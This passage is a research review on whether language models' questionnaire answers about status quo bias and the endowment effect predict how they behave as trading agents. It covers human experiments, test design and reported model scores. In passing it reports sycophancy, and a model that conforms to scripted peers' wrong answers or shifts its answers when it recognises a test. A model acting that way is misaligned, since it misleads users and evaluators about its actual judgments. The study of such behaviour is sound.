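# Whether questionnaire-measured biases in language models predict their behavior as acting agents

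## Status quo bias, the endowment effect and the difference between answering and acting

Status quo bias is the tendency to choose an option more often because it is the current state of affairs. The endowment effect is the tendency to value a thing more, or to be less willing to trade it, because one owns it. Economists and psychologists first documented both in people. Large language models often show the same biases when researchers ask them the classic questions. Companies now also run these models as agents that hold assets, call software tools, navigate websites and work through long tasks. It is less settled whether a model's answers to the questions predict its behavior as an agent.

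Whether agents show a bias is a separate question from whether a questionnaire predicted it. A questionnaire here means any probe in which a model answers a one-shot text question about a described situation or about itself, with no action following. A model might answer every question neutrally but cling to its holdings when acting as an agent, or it might answer like a biased human and then trade freely.

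### The experiments on people

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 unpaid students at Boston University and Harvard a set of decision problems in class. In one version of one problem, the student has inherited a large sum of money and chooses among four investments. The other version offers the same four investments, but a significant part of the inheritance is already invested in one of them, and the student is told that taxes and commissions on any change are insignificant. Each student saw only one version of each problem, so the comparison is between groups.

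In one problem, Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to divide a road-safety budget between two programs. With four unlabeled options, 18% chose a 70–30 split. When the text presented that split as the current allocation, 52% chose it, and when another split was the current allocation, 16% did. The unlabeled group had only 28 students, so no single percentage is very reliable. Pooling all the problems, Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted a simple rule: an option that attracts a share N of choices under neutral wording attracts about 0.17 + 0.83N as the status quo, and about 0.83N when another option is the status quo. Two options that would split a group evenly under neutral wording therefore split it roughly 59 to 41 when one is the status quo. The status quo option's gain over neutral wording is 0.17(1 − N), so unpopular options gain the most. The effect was not uniform, and the difference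 between an option's share as the status quo and as an alternative to it was significant at even the lenient 10% level in only 31 of 54 comparisons.

In another part of the questionnaire, students created their own status quo. As managers of a regional airline, they leased aircraft for one year, then received a new forecast and leased again for the next year, with no cost of switching. In the cleanest version, 87% leased a large fleet when the good forecast came in the first year, but only 66% did so when it came in the second, after a bad year. Two of the four versions showed no significant carry-over.

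Students giving unpaid answers may not choose as they would with something at stake, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found the bias in real choices. Among Harvard employees aged 32 to 41, 33% of those who had enrolled in a health plan before 1980 held the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 12% of new enrollees. The other age groups differed in the same direction, and in an ordinary year fewer than 4% of employees switched plans. But the students and the employees were different people, and nobody compared a person's answers with that person's health plan, so these data do not show whether the questionnaire could have predicted which people would have the bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the bias to be stronger in real decisions than in their questionnaire problems, because people outside the laboratory have habits and commitments and may not notice that there is a choice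 to make.

In the best-known demonstration of the endowment effect, Knetsch (1989), *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, gave 76 students a coffee mug each, had them fill in a short form, and then offered them a large bar of Swiss chocolate in exchange. Of these students, 89% kept the mug. Another 87 students started with the chocolate, and 90% of them kept it. A third group of 55 started with neither and chose between the two, and 56% took the mug. The share preferring the mug therefore ranged from 10% to 89%, depending on which object students received first. To trade, students only had to hold up a piece of colored paper, and assistants swapped the goods on the spot.

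Prices give a finer measure of the endowment effect. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave mugs worth $6 to half of a class of 44 Cornell students. Owners marked the prices at which they would sell, and the others marked the prices at which they would buy. Since the mugs were assigned by chance, about 11 of the 22 should have changed hands in each round, but only 4, 1, 2 and 2 did over four rounds. The median owner wanted $5.25 (willingness to accept), while the median buyer would pay between $2.25 and $2.75 (willingness to pay). The same students had already traded tokens redeemable for fixed sums of cash, making 33 trades over three rounds, exactly the predicted total, so confusion about the rules is a poor explanation for the small number of mug trades.

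A further experiment added a group of "choosers", who owned no mug and picked between a mug and cash at each price. The median seller valued the mug at $7.12, the median chooser at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87. Sellers and choosers faced the same two outcomes, going home with a mug or with money, but the sellers valued the mug more than twice as highly.

Kahneman and colleagues explained this by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. An owner counts parting with the mug as a loss. If this explanation is right, the effect should not arise for goods that people hold only to resell, and it did not arise for the tokens. Kahneman and colleagues also had the impression from informal pilot runs that the effect was more consistent when people physically held the object than when they had a right to receive it later.

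The two biases overlap because keeping a mug is also doing nothing, so Knetsch's exchange experiment alone cannot separate attachment to a possession from attachment to the status quo. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) illustrates both with one anecdote about an economist who had bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle and, once it was worth $200, would neither sell a bottle at that price nor buy another. Two related effects matter particularly for agents. The default effect is choosing an option more often because it is preselected, such as a box already ticked on a website. The disposition effect is selling assets that have gained in price more readily than assets that have lost.

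### One decision, answered and acted out

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer runs it in a loop with a program that reads the model's output, carries out the action it specifies, and adds the result to the model's next input. The model usually specifies an action with a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a function (such as search, click or trade) and its inputs. One complete run on a task is called an episode, and the agent's state and history carry over from step to step within it.

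The word "agent" is also used more loosely. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, apply it to models that receive a persona, such as a socialist or a libertarian, and then respond to an economic scenario. They gave models the road-safety budget problem in this way. The answers had no consequences, so in the terms used here the models were filling in a questionnaire.

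Most tests of bias in models use vignettes, short hypothetical scenarios that end in a choice or a valuation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) builds each test from a situation, a question and a fixed set of options, in two versions that differ only in the part meant to bring out the bias. Knetsch's exchange experiment is easy to write as a vignette. One prompt tells the model that it has received a mug and may keep it or swap it for a chocolate bar of similar price. The model answers, say, "keep", but the mug exists only in the prompt. Other prompts start the model with the chocolate or with neither item, and the researcher counts the answers over many runs.

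Now suppose the mug is in an inventory. The developer instructs the agent to put together a box of goods for a customer and gives it tools for listing its holdings, viewing offers and accepting a trade. The agent lists its holdings and finds one mug, then views the offers and finds the chocolate. If it sends the trade call, the program replaces the mug with the chocolate in the record, and every later step starts from there. Otherwise, the mug stays. An agent may fail to trade because it considers the offer and declines, because it never opens the list of offers, or because it sends the call in the wrong format and gets an error. The final inventory is the same in all three cases, so someone who looks only at that will count them all as "keep".

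A good deal has changed between the two forms:

- In the vignette, ownership is an assertion in the prompt. In the episode it is an entry in a record outside the model, which the agent may have to look up, and which may be there because of its own earlier purchase.
- The swap has consequences. It alters what the agent can do next and perhaps its final score. In a simulated shop those consequences end with the episode; with access to a customer's account, the agent spends somebody's money.
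- The agent has a history. By the time the offer appears, the text in front of it may include twenty earlier steps, with its own reasons for getting the mug in the first place.
- The interface has a shape of its own. A vignette sets out "keep" and "swap" side by side, whereas in many environments keeping takes no action and swapping takes several correct ones.
- The mug may belong to the user. An agent that declines to trade a customer's property without instructions may be showing caution about its authority, which is different from overvaluing the mug.

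If the two forms produce conflicting results, an experimenter will not know which of these differences is responsible unless the design varies them one at a time.

### Stated and revealed preference

Economists have a pair of terms for a similar divide in people. A stated preference is what someone says they prefer when nothing follows from the answer. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from choices. Stefani, Scarpa and Lombardi follow a common usage when they match stated preferences with hypothetical values and revealed preferences with actual ones. Research on language models stretches the second term, since an investigator can infer a preference from thousands of choices between described outcomes that nobody ever brings about. Those choices may show a consistent ordering, but they have no more consequences than a survey answer does. With any "revealed" preference of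 a model it is therefore worth asking whether something followed from the choice. (A self-report, meaning a model's answers about its own traits, attitudes or intentions, belongs on the side of saying as well.)

Researchers have long disagreed about how far to trust stated preferences. According to Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), some researchers and policymakers treat survey responses as truthful whatever the method, while others regard them as answers to inconsequential questions and may dismiss the whole approach. The main worry is hypothetical bias, which Alfnes, Yue and Jensen describe as a greater willingness to spend when the question is inconsequential than when real payment follows. A meta-analysis of 29 experimental studies found that people overstated values by a factor of about three on average. The size of the overstatement depended on the method of asking, on whether the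 good was public or private, and on whether people were buying or selling. Stefani and colleagues cite a review of 35 observations in which the ratio of hypothetical to actual value ranged from 0.75 to 26, so in at least one case people understated.

The gap between owners' and buyers' valuations is a separate quantity from how high those valuations are. Hypothetical surveys correctly indicated that the gap exists, but not how large it is. Hunters in a 1970s survey would pay $247 on average to prevent the loss of a duck habitat, but demanded $1,044 to accept it. Knetsch reports that later experiments with real goods and cash gave much the same kind of result. But in an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, the ratio of selling to buying prices was 77 in hypothetical survey responses, 6.1 in the first potentially binding auction and 5.6 in the last, so the survey responses overstated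 the ratio more than tenfold.

Experience in real markets can shrink the gap further. List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, found that it plays a significant role in eliminating the endowment effect, and the most experienced dealers showed no reluctance to trade. Because people without the bias may simply be the ones who become dealers, List (2011) induced the experience experimentally and found that experience alone could still remove the anomaly. The kind of experience evidently matters, since four or five classroom rounds did not eliminate the effect for Kahneman and colleagues. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, separate uncertainty about which good one prefers from uncertainty about trading itself, and conjecture that the latter matters most.

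The experiments themselves may also produce the gap. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay-Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, suspected that participants misunderstand how experimenters elicit prices. A standard method draws a price at random and makes the owner sell at that price if it meets the owner's stated minimum, so overstating the minimum can only lose a good sale. People used to haggling may overstate it anyway. Plott and Zeiler combined anonymity, practice and extensive training on a version of this method, and found no gap. Random prices alone had not removed the gap in an earlier experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, where the median price was $5.75 for sellers and $2.25 for buyers.

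Isoni, Loomes and Sugden confirmed that there was no gap for mugs under these procedures but found a persistent one for lotteries, which also appeared in data that the 2005 paper had left out. Plott and Zeiler (2011) replied that, for ordinary goods, changing the procedure can make the gap appear or disappear. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) then failed to replicate the original study. The claim that careful training abolishes the effect therefore has one independent confirmation and one failed replication for mugs, and it looks wrong for lotteries.

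## What it takes to show that a questionnaire predicts behavior

Hypothetical surveys got the direction of the gap between owners and buyers right but could get its size badly wrong, so readers could fairly disagree about whether the surveys predicted behavior. "Predict" is just as ambiguous when applied to language models, and people use it for three claims that need different data.

The weakest claim is that the bias appears on average in both the questionnaire and the agent task. Testing it requires a control condition in each, to show what models choose when no option is already owned or presented as the status quo. The two tests can use different models, just as Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave their questionnaire to students but examined the health plans of employees. Finding the bias in both places is useful, but it doesn't show which models will have it.

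A more useful claim is that models with higher scores act more biased. Showing this requires a questionnaire score and a separate measurement of behavior for each of many models. The sample size is the number of models, so running each of 11 models a thousand times gives 11 precise data points, not 11,000. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) did this with 17 models. It compared scores on a standard sexism test with the wording of reference letters the models wrote for men and women, and scores on a racism test with the neighborhoods the models recommended to white and Black users. The correlations were negative, so models that scored as more biased tended to act less biased.

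The remaining claim is that one model's score tracks its own behavior as conditions change. A researcher can test this with a single model by measuring it under many conditions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) ran each of 11 models under 54 conditions, varying the randomness of the output, the random seed and the standing instructions, and correlated self-reports with behavior within each model. A developer needs this within-model claim to know whether new instructions will make an agent less biased, while someone choosing which model to buy needs the between-model claim.

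One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose four models have endowment effects of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on a questionnaire, and 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 as agents. The average is 0.35 in both settings, but the model with the lowest questionnaire score is the most biased agent. A prompt about opportunity costs might still lower both numbers in all four models, so that score and behavior move together within each one. A single correlation over all the data would mix the negative relationship between models with the positive one within them. One remedy, which Kocielnik and colleagues used as a check, is a regression that enters each model's average score separately from its deviations around that average.

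Even if a score correlates with behavior across runs of one model, changing the score may not change the behavior. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), models stated a plan and then bid in sealed auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. A plan's language predicted the direction of the bid that followed. But when the models received a risk-seeking persona, aggressive language rose by 60 percentage points and the bids stayed flat. Similarly, in *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), an agent playing a bank trader inherited a real trader's past messages as its own. This more than doubled its verbal agreement with a rival bank's requests but did not change its trades.

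### The exchange test

Knetsch's exchange experiment can be run as a questionnaire prompt or an agent episode, and the endowment effect is calculated the same way in both. The researcher randomly assigns good A to half of the runs and good B to the other half, then offers a swap. The endowment effect is the share of runs starting with A that end with A, minus the share of runs starting with B that end with A. If 80% of the runs starting with A keep A and 70% of those starting with B keep B, then 30% of the runs starting with B end with A, and the effect is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. For Knetsch's students, the effect was 0.89 − 0.10 = 0.79.

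Both groups are necessary because a keep rate alone doesn't separate the effect of ownership from a preference for the item. A model that always chooses A will keep A when given it and trade B for it, so the measured effect is 1 − 1 = 0. With 100 independent runs in each group, the 95% margin of error around an effect of 0.50 is about ±0.12, and halving it takes 400 runs per group.

A failed trade looks the same in the results as a decision to keep the item. Suppose an agent has no endowment effect, but 10% of its attempted trades fail because of tool-call errors. Some A-owners who wanted B stay with A, some B-owners who wanted A stay with B, and the calculated effect is 0.10. More generally, if a share f of attempted trades fail, a real effect E is measured as E + f(1 − E). Failure rates differ between models and between interfaces. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) measured eleven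 models on up to 32 equivalent ways of declaring the same tools and found large, model-specific differences in success. Two models could therefore appear to differ in attachment only because one makes fewer errors with a particular trade function. Ordering the agent to swap in some episodes and counting the failures gives an estimate of f.

The order of the options can also distort questionnaire scores. If "keep" is always the first option, a model that always picks the first option scores 1.0, the maximum. If good A is always first, the same habit looks like a preference for A, and the measured effect is zero. Shuffling the order and averaging the results removes the habit from the score.

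### When keeping is reasonable

An agent that values its goods perfectly consistently could show an exchange effect of 0.50 without making a mistake. Suppose a swap takes fees, time or steps that the agent values at c, so it swaps only when it values the other good at least c more than its own. When the two goods differ in value by less than c, owners of A and owners of B both keep what they have. The exchange effect then equals the share of cases in which the difference is that small.

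*Strategic Inertia and Institutional Change* (2026) applies the same idea to a two-player game by giving each player a fixed penalty for departing from the inherited action. A higher penalty produces more inertia. The penalty can stand for transaction costs or psychological attachment, and the equations are the same either way. Counting how many goods an agent keeps therefore cannot show whether it is attached to them or sensibly avoiding transaction costs. The experimenter has to remove those costs, for example by making "keep" and "swap" each take one tool call of the same form. Otherwise, an agent told to finish in few steps has a good reason to keep its goods.

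Uncertainty is another good reason for an agent to keep a mug rather than swap it for chocolate. The agent may have inspected the mug but have only the seller's description of the chocolate, so it is sensible to discount that description, especially if the agent cannot reverse the swap. In a long task, uncertainty can also be a reason to switch, since trying an unfamiliar supplier early gives the agent information it can use later.

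An agent that is indifferent between the goods loses nothing by keeping the one it has, and if it always keeps it, its exchange effect is 1.0. Adding ten cents to the offer reveals the indifference, because such an agent will then swap, while an agent that overvalues its mug by a dollar will still refuse.

Incomplete preferences are harder to deal with. An agent has them when it neither ranks one good above the other nor regards them as equal. Someone torn between a career in law and one in music may be in this position, and an extra $100 a year in law would not decide the matter. An agent with such preferences can refuse the sweetened swap whichever good it starts with, so it will look just like an agent with an endowment effect. The refusals do it no harm by its own standards, as long as it never trades to something it ranks below what it has.

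A researcher can avoid most of these difficulties by stating what the goods are worth. If a mug is worth $6 to the customer and a chocolate bar is worth $7, and swapping is free, each mug that the agent keeps costs the customer a dollar. But a capable model may then just do the subtraction. An effect that disappears under these conditions might still appear when values are vague, which is when people show it too.

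A test of status quo bias must distinguish a preference for the current option from a tendency not to act. *CogBias* (2026) lists status quo bias alongside omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful omissions less harshly than equally harmful actions, and credits Ritov and Baron with separating the two experimentally in 1992. They are easy to separate in an agent environment. In half of the episodes, the program swaps the goods at the end unless the agent sends a call to prevent it. An agent that prefers to keep its mug sends the call, while an agent that only tends not to act ends up with the chocolate.

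### Noise and the number of models

Even if the two settings share a bias, random error in either measurement makes the correlation look weaker than it is. The standard formula for this attenuation is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the behavioral measure)

where reliability runs from 0, for pure noise, to 1, for perfect agreement on repetition. A true correlation of 0.6, with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, shows up as 0.6 × √0.35, or about 0.36. The table gives the number of models needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6 at the usual 5% significance level.

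| Reliability of questionnaire | Reliability of behavior | Expected observed r | Models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 85 |

With 11 models, a correlation reaches significance only above about 0.60. If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, even a perfect true correlation would be expected to appear as 0.59. If the true correlation is 0.6, such a study has roughly an 18% chance of finding a significant result, and any significant result will overstate the correlation. A null result from 11 models is therefore very weak evidence that questionnaires fail to predict behavior. Adding models helps less when several come from one developer and share most of their training. It may be easier to improve the measurements with more runs and more varied items than to find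 another forty distinct models.

The within-model design avoids this limit because its observations are conditions. Kocielnik and colleagues used 54 conditions per model, which lowers the threshold for a single model to about 0.27 if the conditions are independent. But reliability still limits how strong a correlation the design can detect. Kocielnik and colleagues also compared each model's behavior in a conversation that included the questionnaire with its behavior in a fresh one. The correlation was 0.98 for a test of implicit bias, 0.41 for a risky card game and −0.02 for sycophancy (deferring to others' stated views). The low correlations may partly reflect the questionnaire's influence on later behavior rather than noise, which is a reason to run the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations.

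High reliability can also mislead. Jung and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient for validity, and *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) shows why. Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory that asks about each trait in both directions. An anxious person agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool", so across people the average answers to the two kinds of item correlate at −0.82. Across models the correlation was +0.68, meaning that models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other. Meyer and colleagues estimate that this tendency to answer toward one end of the scale accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. Five of the models gave the same number for every item, so their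 answers were perfectly consistent but contained no information about their personalities.

The attenuation formula estimates the true correlation between two measurements by correcting the observed one for measurement error. It assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, and a response habit, such as favoring option A, can break that assumption. If the habit affects only the questionnaire, it can raise reliability without adding information about behavior. If the agent also chooses from lettered options, the habit can make the two scores correlate even when neither measures the intended bias. The formula is therefore unsafe to use until researchers have balanced the order and direction of the options.

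### Why a score might or might not carry over

The simplest reason to expect a questionnaire to predict a model's behavior is that the same weights, the numbers set during training, produce both its answers and the tool calls it makes as an agent. If those weights encode a general reluctance to give things up, models should rank in roughly the same order of reluctance on the questionnaire and as agents. Further training that lowers a model's questionnaire score should also make it trade more freely as an agent.

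Shared training text is a related reason, but it leads to a different prediction. Models learn from writing by people who have these biases and from many descriptions of the experiments. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tests the conjecture that models' loss aversion mimics people's. It gives models experimental results in which people are either loss averse or, contrary to the usual finding, gain seeking. If the bias comes from imitation, it may well appear on average in both answers and episodes. But models that learned from much the same text may differ little from one another, leaving hardly any variation between models for a questionnaire to predict.

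A model's knowledge of classic experiments could also distort its questionnaire answers. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) presents classic experiments in four versions. The prompt either names the experiment or doesn't, and it uses either the textbook scenario or invented content with the same structure. When the prompt did not name the experiment, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed a group of scripted peers who all gave an obviously wrong answer. When the prompt named it, the model followed them 83% of the time on the textbook task and 39% on the invented one. Naming the experiment also raised the framing effect, the tendency to prefer a sure option more when outcomes are described as gains than as losses, from 0.02 to 0.62. The effect was larger still on invented content, at 0.79, so recall of the textbook result cannot fully explain it. The name may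 also work as a hint about how to answer.

An agent filling a customer's order gets no such label. If questionnaire scores depend on the model recognizing the textbook scenario, they should shrink when the researcher disguises it, and the disguised version should predict agents' behavior better. This is still a prediction, because Bose did not test status quo bias or the endowment effect and used only one model for four of the five completed experiments.

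Developers also train models to help users, which gives the models a reason to ignore attachments that a person would act on. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked models for selling and buying prices for ordinary consumer goods, and every model set selling prices lower than buying prices, the reverse of the human pattern. The paper suggests the models may have been naming a fair price when the question called for a self-interested one. If so, a model's answers should depend heavily on who owns the item, and as an agent it should trade readily when the user gains. A questionnaire about the model's own possessions would then predict poorly how it handles a customer's.

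It is also unclear what owning a mug could mean to a language model, which will never drink from it. An experiment on chimpanzees, described in Vanderbilt University's *monkey business* (2013), suggests how much usefulness can matter. Jones, Brosnan and colleagues gave chimpanzees one of two tools and offered to exchange it. When the animals could reach food, many kept whichever tool they had, even if they preferred the other, but they traded freely when food was absent or out of reach. If language models resemble chimpanzees in this, an agent should hold on to an asset only when it serves the current task, and a vignette that leaves out the task will miss this behavior.

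A change of context can also reverse a tendency. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) found that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. When the models saw how an expert and an algorithm had performed and had to place an incentivized bet on one of them, they disproportionately chose the algorithm, even when it had done worse. The models saw this track record only when betting, so the reversal may be due to the added information as well as the change from rating to betting.

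*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) reports that agents in multi-round games often began by switching their answers in all or nearly all cases. They generally ended up switching much more than people did, even when keeping the same answer could have helped. A model could favor the status quo in a vignette but constantly abandon it as an agent. If context matters this much, the measured bias should change more when the interface changes than when the model does.

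### Studies that pair the two settings

A non-exhaustive search of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no study that gave the same models both a questionnaire on the endowment effect or status quo bias and a matched agent task. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested preselected products on shopping agents in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. They also say that research on bias in such systems has focused mostly on text output.

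In *Shachi*, Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing whether questionnaire answers predict agents' behavior, but they study the reverse, whether acting changes later answers. They put agents running on GPT-4o-mini through a simulated economy, then gave them Malberg and colleagues' bias test with their memories of the economy intact. These agents scored higher on the endowment effect and lower on loss aversion than agents without those memories. Kuroki and colleagues suggest that experience of owning assets may be responsible, though the comparison rests on one model and three repetitions.

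Paired designs exist for other tendencies. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) found that all five models it tested gave donation advice in line with their preferences, but it found no significant effect of preference on agentic tasks in any of them.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested how the order of evidence affects the answers of ten models. They built small fictional worlds, each with a question, a right and a wrong candidate answer, and at most a few dozen short documents. In the agent version, the first page of search results held one document for each candidate and a neutral one, and the agent had three tool calls for searching and opening documents. They detected an effect in nine models, where putting the wrong candidate's document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points.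 When the prompt supplied all the evidence in full, they detected an effect in only one model, Qwen3-Next, of 7.5 points.

In the prompt version alone, MiniMax M2.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol seemed unaffected by order, with effects of 0.5 and 0.0 points. When they acted as agents, the effects were 66 and 45.5 points. Nine of the ten prompt scores were within a point of zero, so they provide almost no basis for ranking the models. Some of the gap may come from a difference in difficulty, since the agents saw only nine-word excerpts until they used a call to open a document, and Xiao and Yu do not treat the two tasks as matched.

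Their logs also show whether an agent that answered wrongly had opened the document supporting the right answer. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials where it opened the right document and in 43% of the 142 trials where it didn't. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66% of the 181 trials where it opened the right document. In an exchange experiment, logging whether the agent viewed the offer would similarly distinguish missing the alternative from rejecting it.

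## What one-shot prompts find

A questionnaire score that can predict how a model acts as an agent should at least predict how that model answers a different questionnaire about the same bias. Status quo bias scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a widely tested model, don't do this.

### The road-safety budget

Horton and colleagues put the road-safety problem to 24 simulated respondents. Each is a persona written into the prompt, with one of twelve beliefs about the importance of car and highway safety, who either owns a car or doesn't. The respondent picks one of four splits of the budget between cars and highways (70–30, 60–40, 50–50 or 30–70), and each version of the question presents a different split as the current one. Because a model keeps no memory between separate prompts, the same respondent can answer all four versions without noticing the manipulation, which students could not have done.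 The February 2026 version of the paper covers five models and 6,999 choices.

Horton and colleagues analyze the choices with a conditional logit, a standard model of choice among several options:

P(option i) = exp(β·Sᵢ + γ·Aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·Sⱼ + γ·Aⱼ)

Here S is 1 for the current split and 0 for the others, and A is the percentage going to car safety. Being the status quo multiplies an option's odds by e^β, so a β of zero means no bias. The last column of the table converts β into the share of choices the status quo would get among four otherwise equally attractive options. Without bias, that share would be 25%.

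| Respondents | β | Odds multiplied by | Share for the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.931 | 2.5 | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.911 | 2.5 | 45% |
| DeepSeek | 0.762 | 2.1 | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.703 | 2.0 | 40% |
| Students (Samuelson and Zeckhauser) | 0.60 | 1.8 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.316 | 1.4 | 31% |

The students' row comes from setting N = 0.25 in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's pooled rule, which covers all their problems, not just this one. On that rough comparison, four of the five models are more biased than the students.

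A habit of choosing the first option probably does not explain these results. When 60–40 is the current split, 70–30 is still listed first, so the habit would favor 70–30 and mainly affect γ.

Horton and colleagues also tried replacing S with an option's distance from the current split. Each percentage point of distance then lowers the odds of choosing that option by 2% to 4%, depending on the model. For GPT-4, the odds of choosing a split 40 points away are about a fifth of the odds of choosing the current one. This version fits slightly less well, but it suggests an agent that is drawn toward nearby numbers and would change the budget in small steps, whereas the version with S suggests one that is attached to the current budget and would leave it alone.

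The personas are a bigger obstacle to prediction. Horton and colleagues use models to learn about people, so their coefficients measure how a model portrays citizens with opinions about cars. An agent that manages a budget usually has no persona. In Horton and colleagues' games about dividing money, the models followed their personas closely. Without a persona, Llama 3 tended to choose selfishly, while the other three models tended to choose the largest total payoff.

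### Management scenarios reverse the sign

The 2024 benchmark by Malberg and colleagues puts a model in the position of a manager, for example one deciding whether a drug should go on to the next phase of trials. It has 200 such scenarios and five tests per scenario for each of 30 biases, so each of the 20 models took 1,000 tests of status quo bias. Each of these tests has two versions, which label different options as the status quo. In both, the model rates its preference between the two options on a seven-point scale. Scores range from −1 to 1 and are positive if the model favors whichever option has the label, negative if it favors the alternative.

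The average was strongly negative, meaning the models tended to prefer change. The only other bias with a strongly negative average was the disposition effect. The models tended to sell the asset that had lost value, which is the opposite of the human pattern.

GPT-4o scored −0.43 for status quo bias, although its budget answers showed a mild bias toward the status quo. The two tests differ in too many ways to identify the reason. The budget test is a textbook problem that uses personas and four numerical options. The other test presents a manager with two courses of action, in scenarios whose details GPT-4o filled in itself. Presenting a manager with a decision may also suggest that something needs to change. Someone forecasting GPT-4o's behavior as an agent would get opposite predictions from the two questionnaires.

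### Prices for a mug

For the endowment effect, Malberg and colleagues ask for the lowest price at which the model would sell an asset it owns and the highest price it would pay for the same asset. Both answers are on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The score is

(selling price − buying price) / the larger of the two

A selling price of 60 and a buying price of 40 differ by 20, which divided by the larger price gives 0.33. Dividing by the larger price makes cheap and expensive assets comparable, but it also means that a ten-point gap gives 0.5 between prices of 20 and 10 and only 0.1 between 100 and 90. The Cornell students in the mug experiment had a median selling price of $5.25 and a median buying price of about $2.50, which would give 0.52.

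GPT-4o averaged 0.06 for the endowment effect. Since a single test cannot give a nonzero score much smaller than 0.1, GPT-4o must have named equal prices in many tests, or positive and negative gaps must have canceled out. It scored 0.62 for loss aversion, the usual explanation of the endowment effect in people. The loss aversion test offers a choice between a sure gain and a gamble that might lose money, so ordinary caution about risk also raises the score. Still, high loss aversion with almost no endowment effect suggests that the human explanation does not fully apply to GPT-4o.

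The reversed prices in *Sparks of Rationality*, where every model would sell for less than it would pay, come from prompts about ordinary goods such as a mug, a notebook or an umbrella. In one version, the model is told that it has just been given the item and has to state the minimum price it would accept. In the other, it is told that it does not own the item and has to state the maximum it would pay. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, had an average selling price of $5.17 and an average buying price of $7.89, which would be about −0.34 on Malberg and colleagues' scale.

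One possible reason is that a request to sell suggests an owner who wants to be rid of the thing. *Sparks of Rationality* tested this on Qwen3-4B with two more selling prompts:

| What the prompt describes | Average price |
|---|---|
| Selling an item the model bought and now wants to get rid of | $3.84 |
| Selling an unexpected gift that someone else wants to buy | $4.13 |
| Selling an item the model has just been given | $5.17 |
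| Buying the item | $7.89 |

Describing an eager buyer instead of an eager seller raised the selling price by only 29 cents and left it far below the buying price, so the wish to unload the item explains little of the reversal. The fair-price explanation remains untested. The paper describes the increase in selling price as holding across its conditions, but in its own figures the gift prompt gave the lower price, $3.97 against $5.23, when the researchers altered the model's internal activations to induce sadness.

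A lack of loss aversion cannot explain the reversal either. Qwen3-4B weighed gains and losses about equally in coin-flip gambles, which would explain equal buying and selling prices but not selling prices below buying prices.

If these prices are taken literally, an agent would trade too much, whereas the Cornell students traded too little. It would pay up to $7.89 for a mug and then sell it for as little as $5.17, losing up to $2.72 each time. A simulated market could test this, though an agent with a record of its purchases might notice the loss and stop. These prices come from small models, and larger ones may give different prices.

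Evidence from exchange tests is much thinner. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025) describes chatbots built to answer as members of small-scale societies. In its exchange test, a chatbot playing a member of the Aché of Paraguay named two foods it liked, palm pith and guava. The experimenter showed it pictures of both, told it that it owned one and offered a swap, which it refused. In the main text the chatbot keeps the guava, but in the appendix it keeps the palm pith. González Bonorino and colleagues present the test as a demonstration of a method for piloting field studies. Because it was a single conversation without random assignment, it cannot show an endowment effect.

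### Newer and larger models

The scores above come mostly from models several generations old. Knowing how biases change as models improve would help us guess how newer ones would answer. To study this, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked each of twelve models from the period of GPT-4 and Claude 3 sixteen classic questions 100 times and classified every response as rational, human-like or neither.

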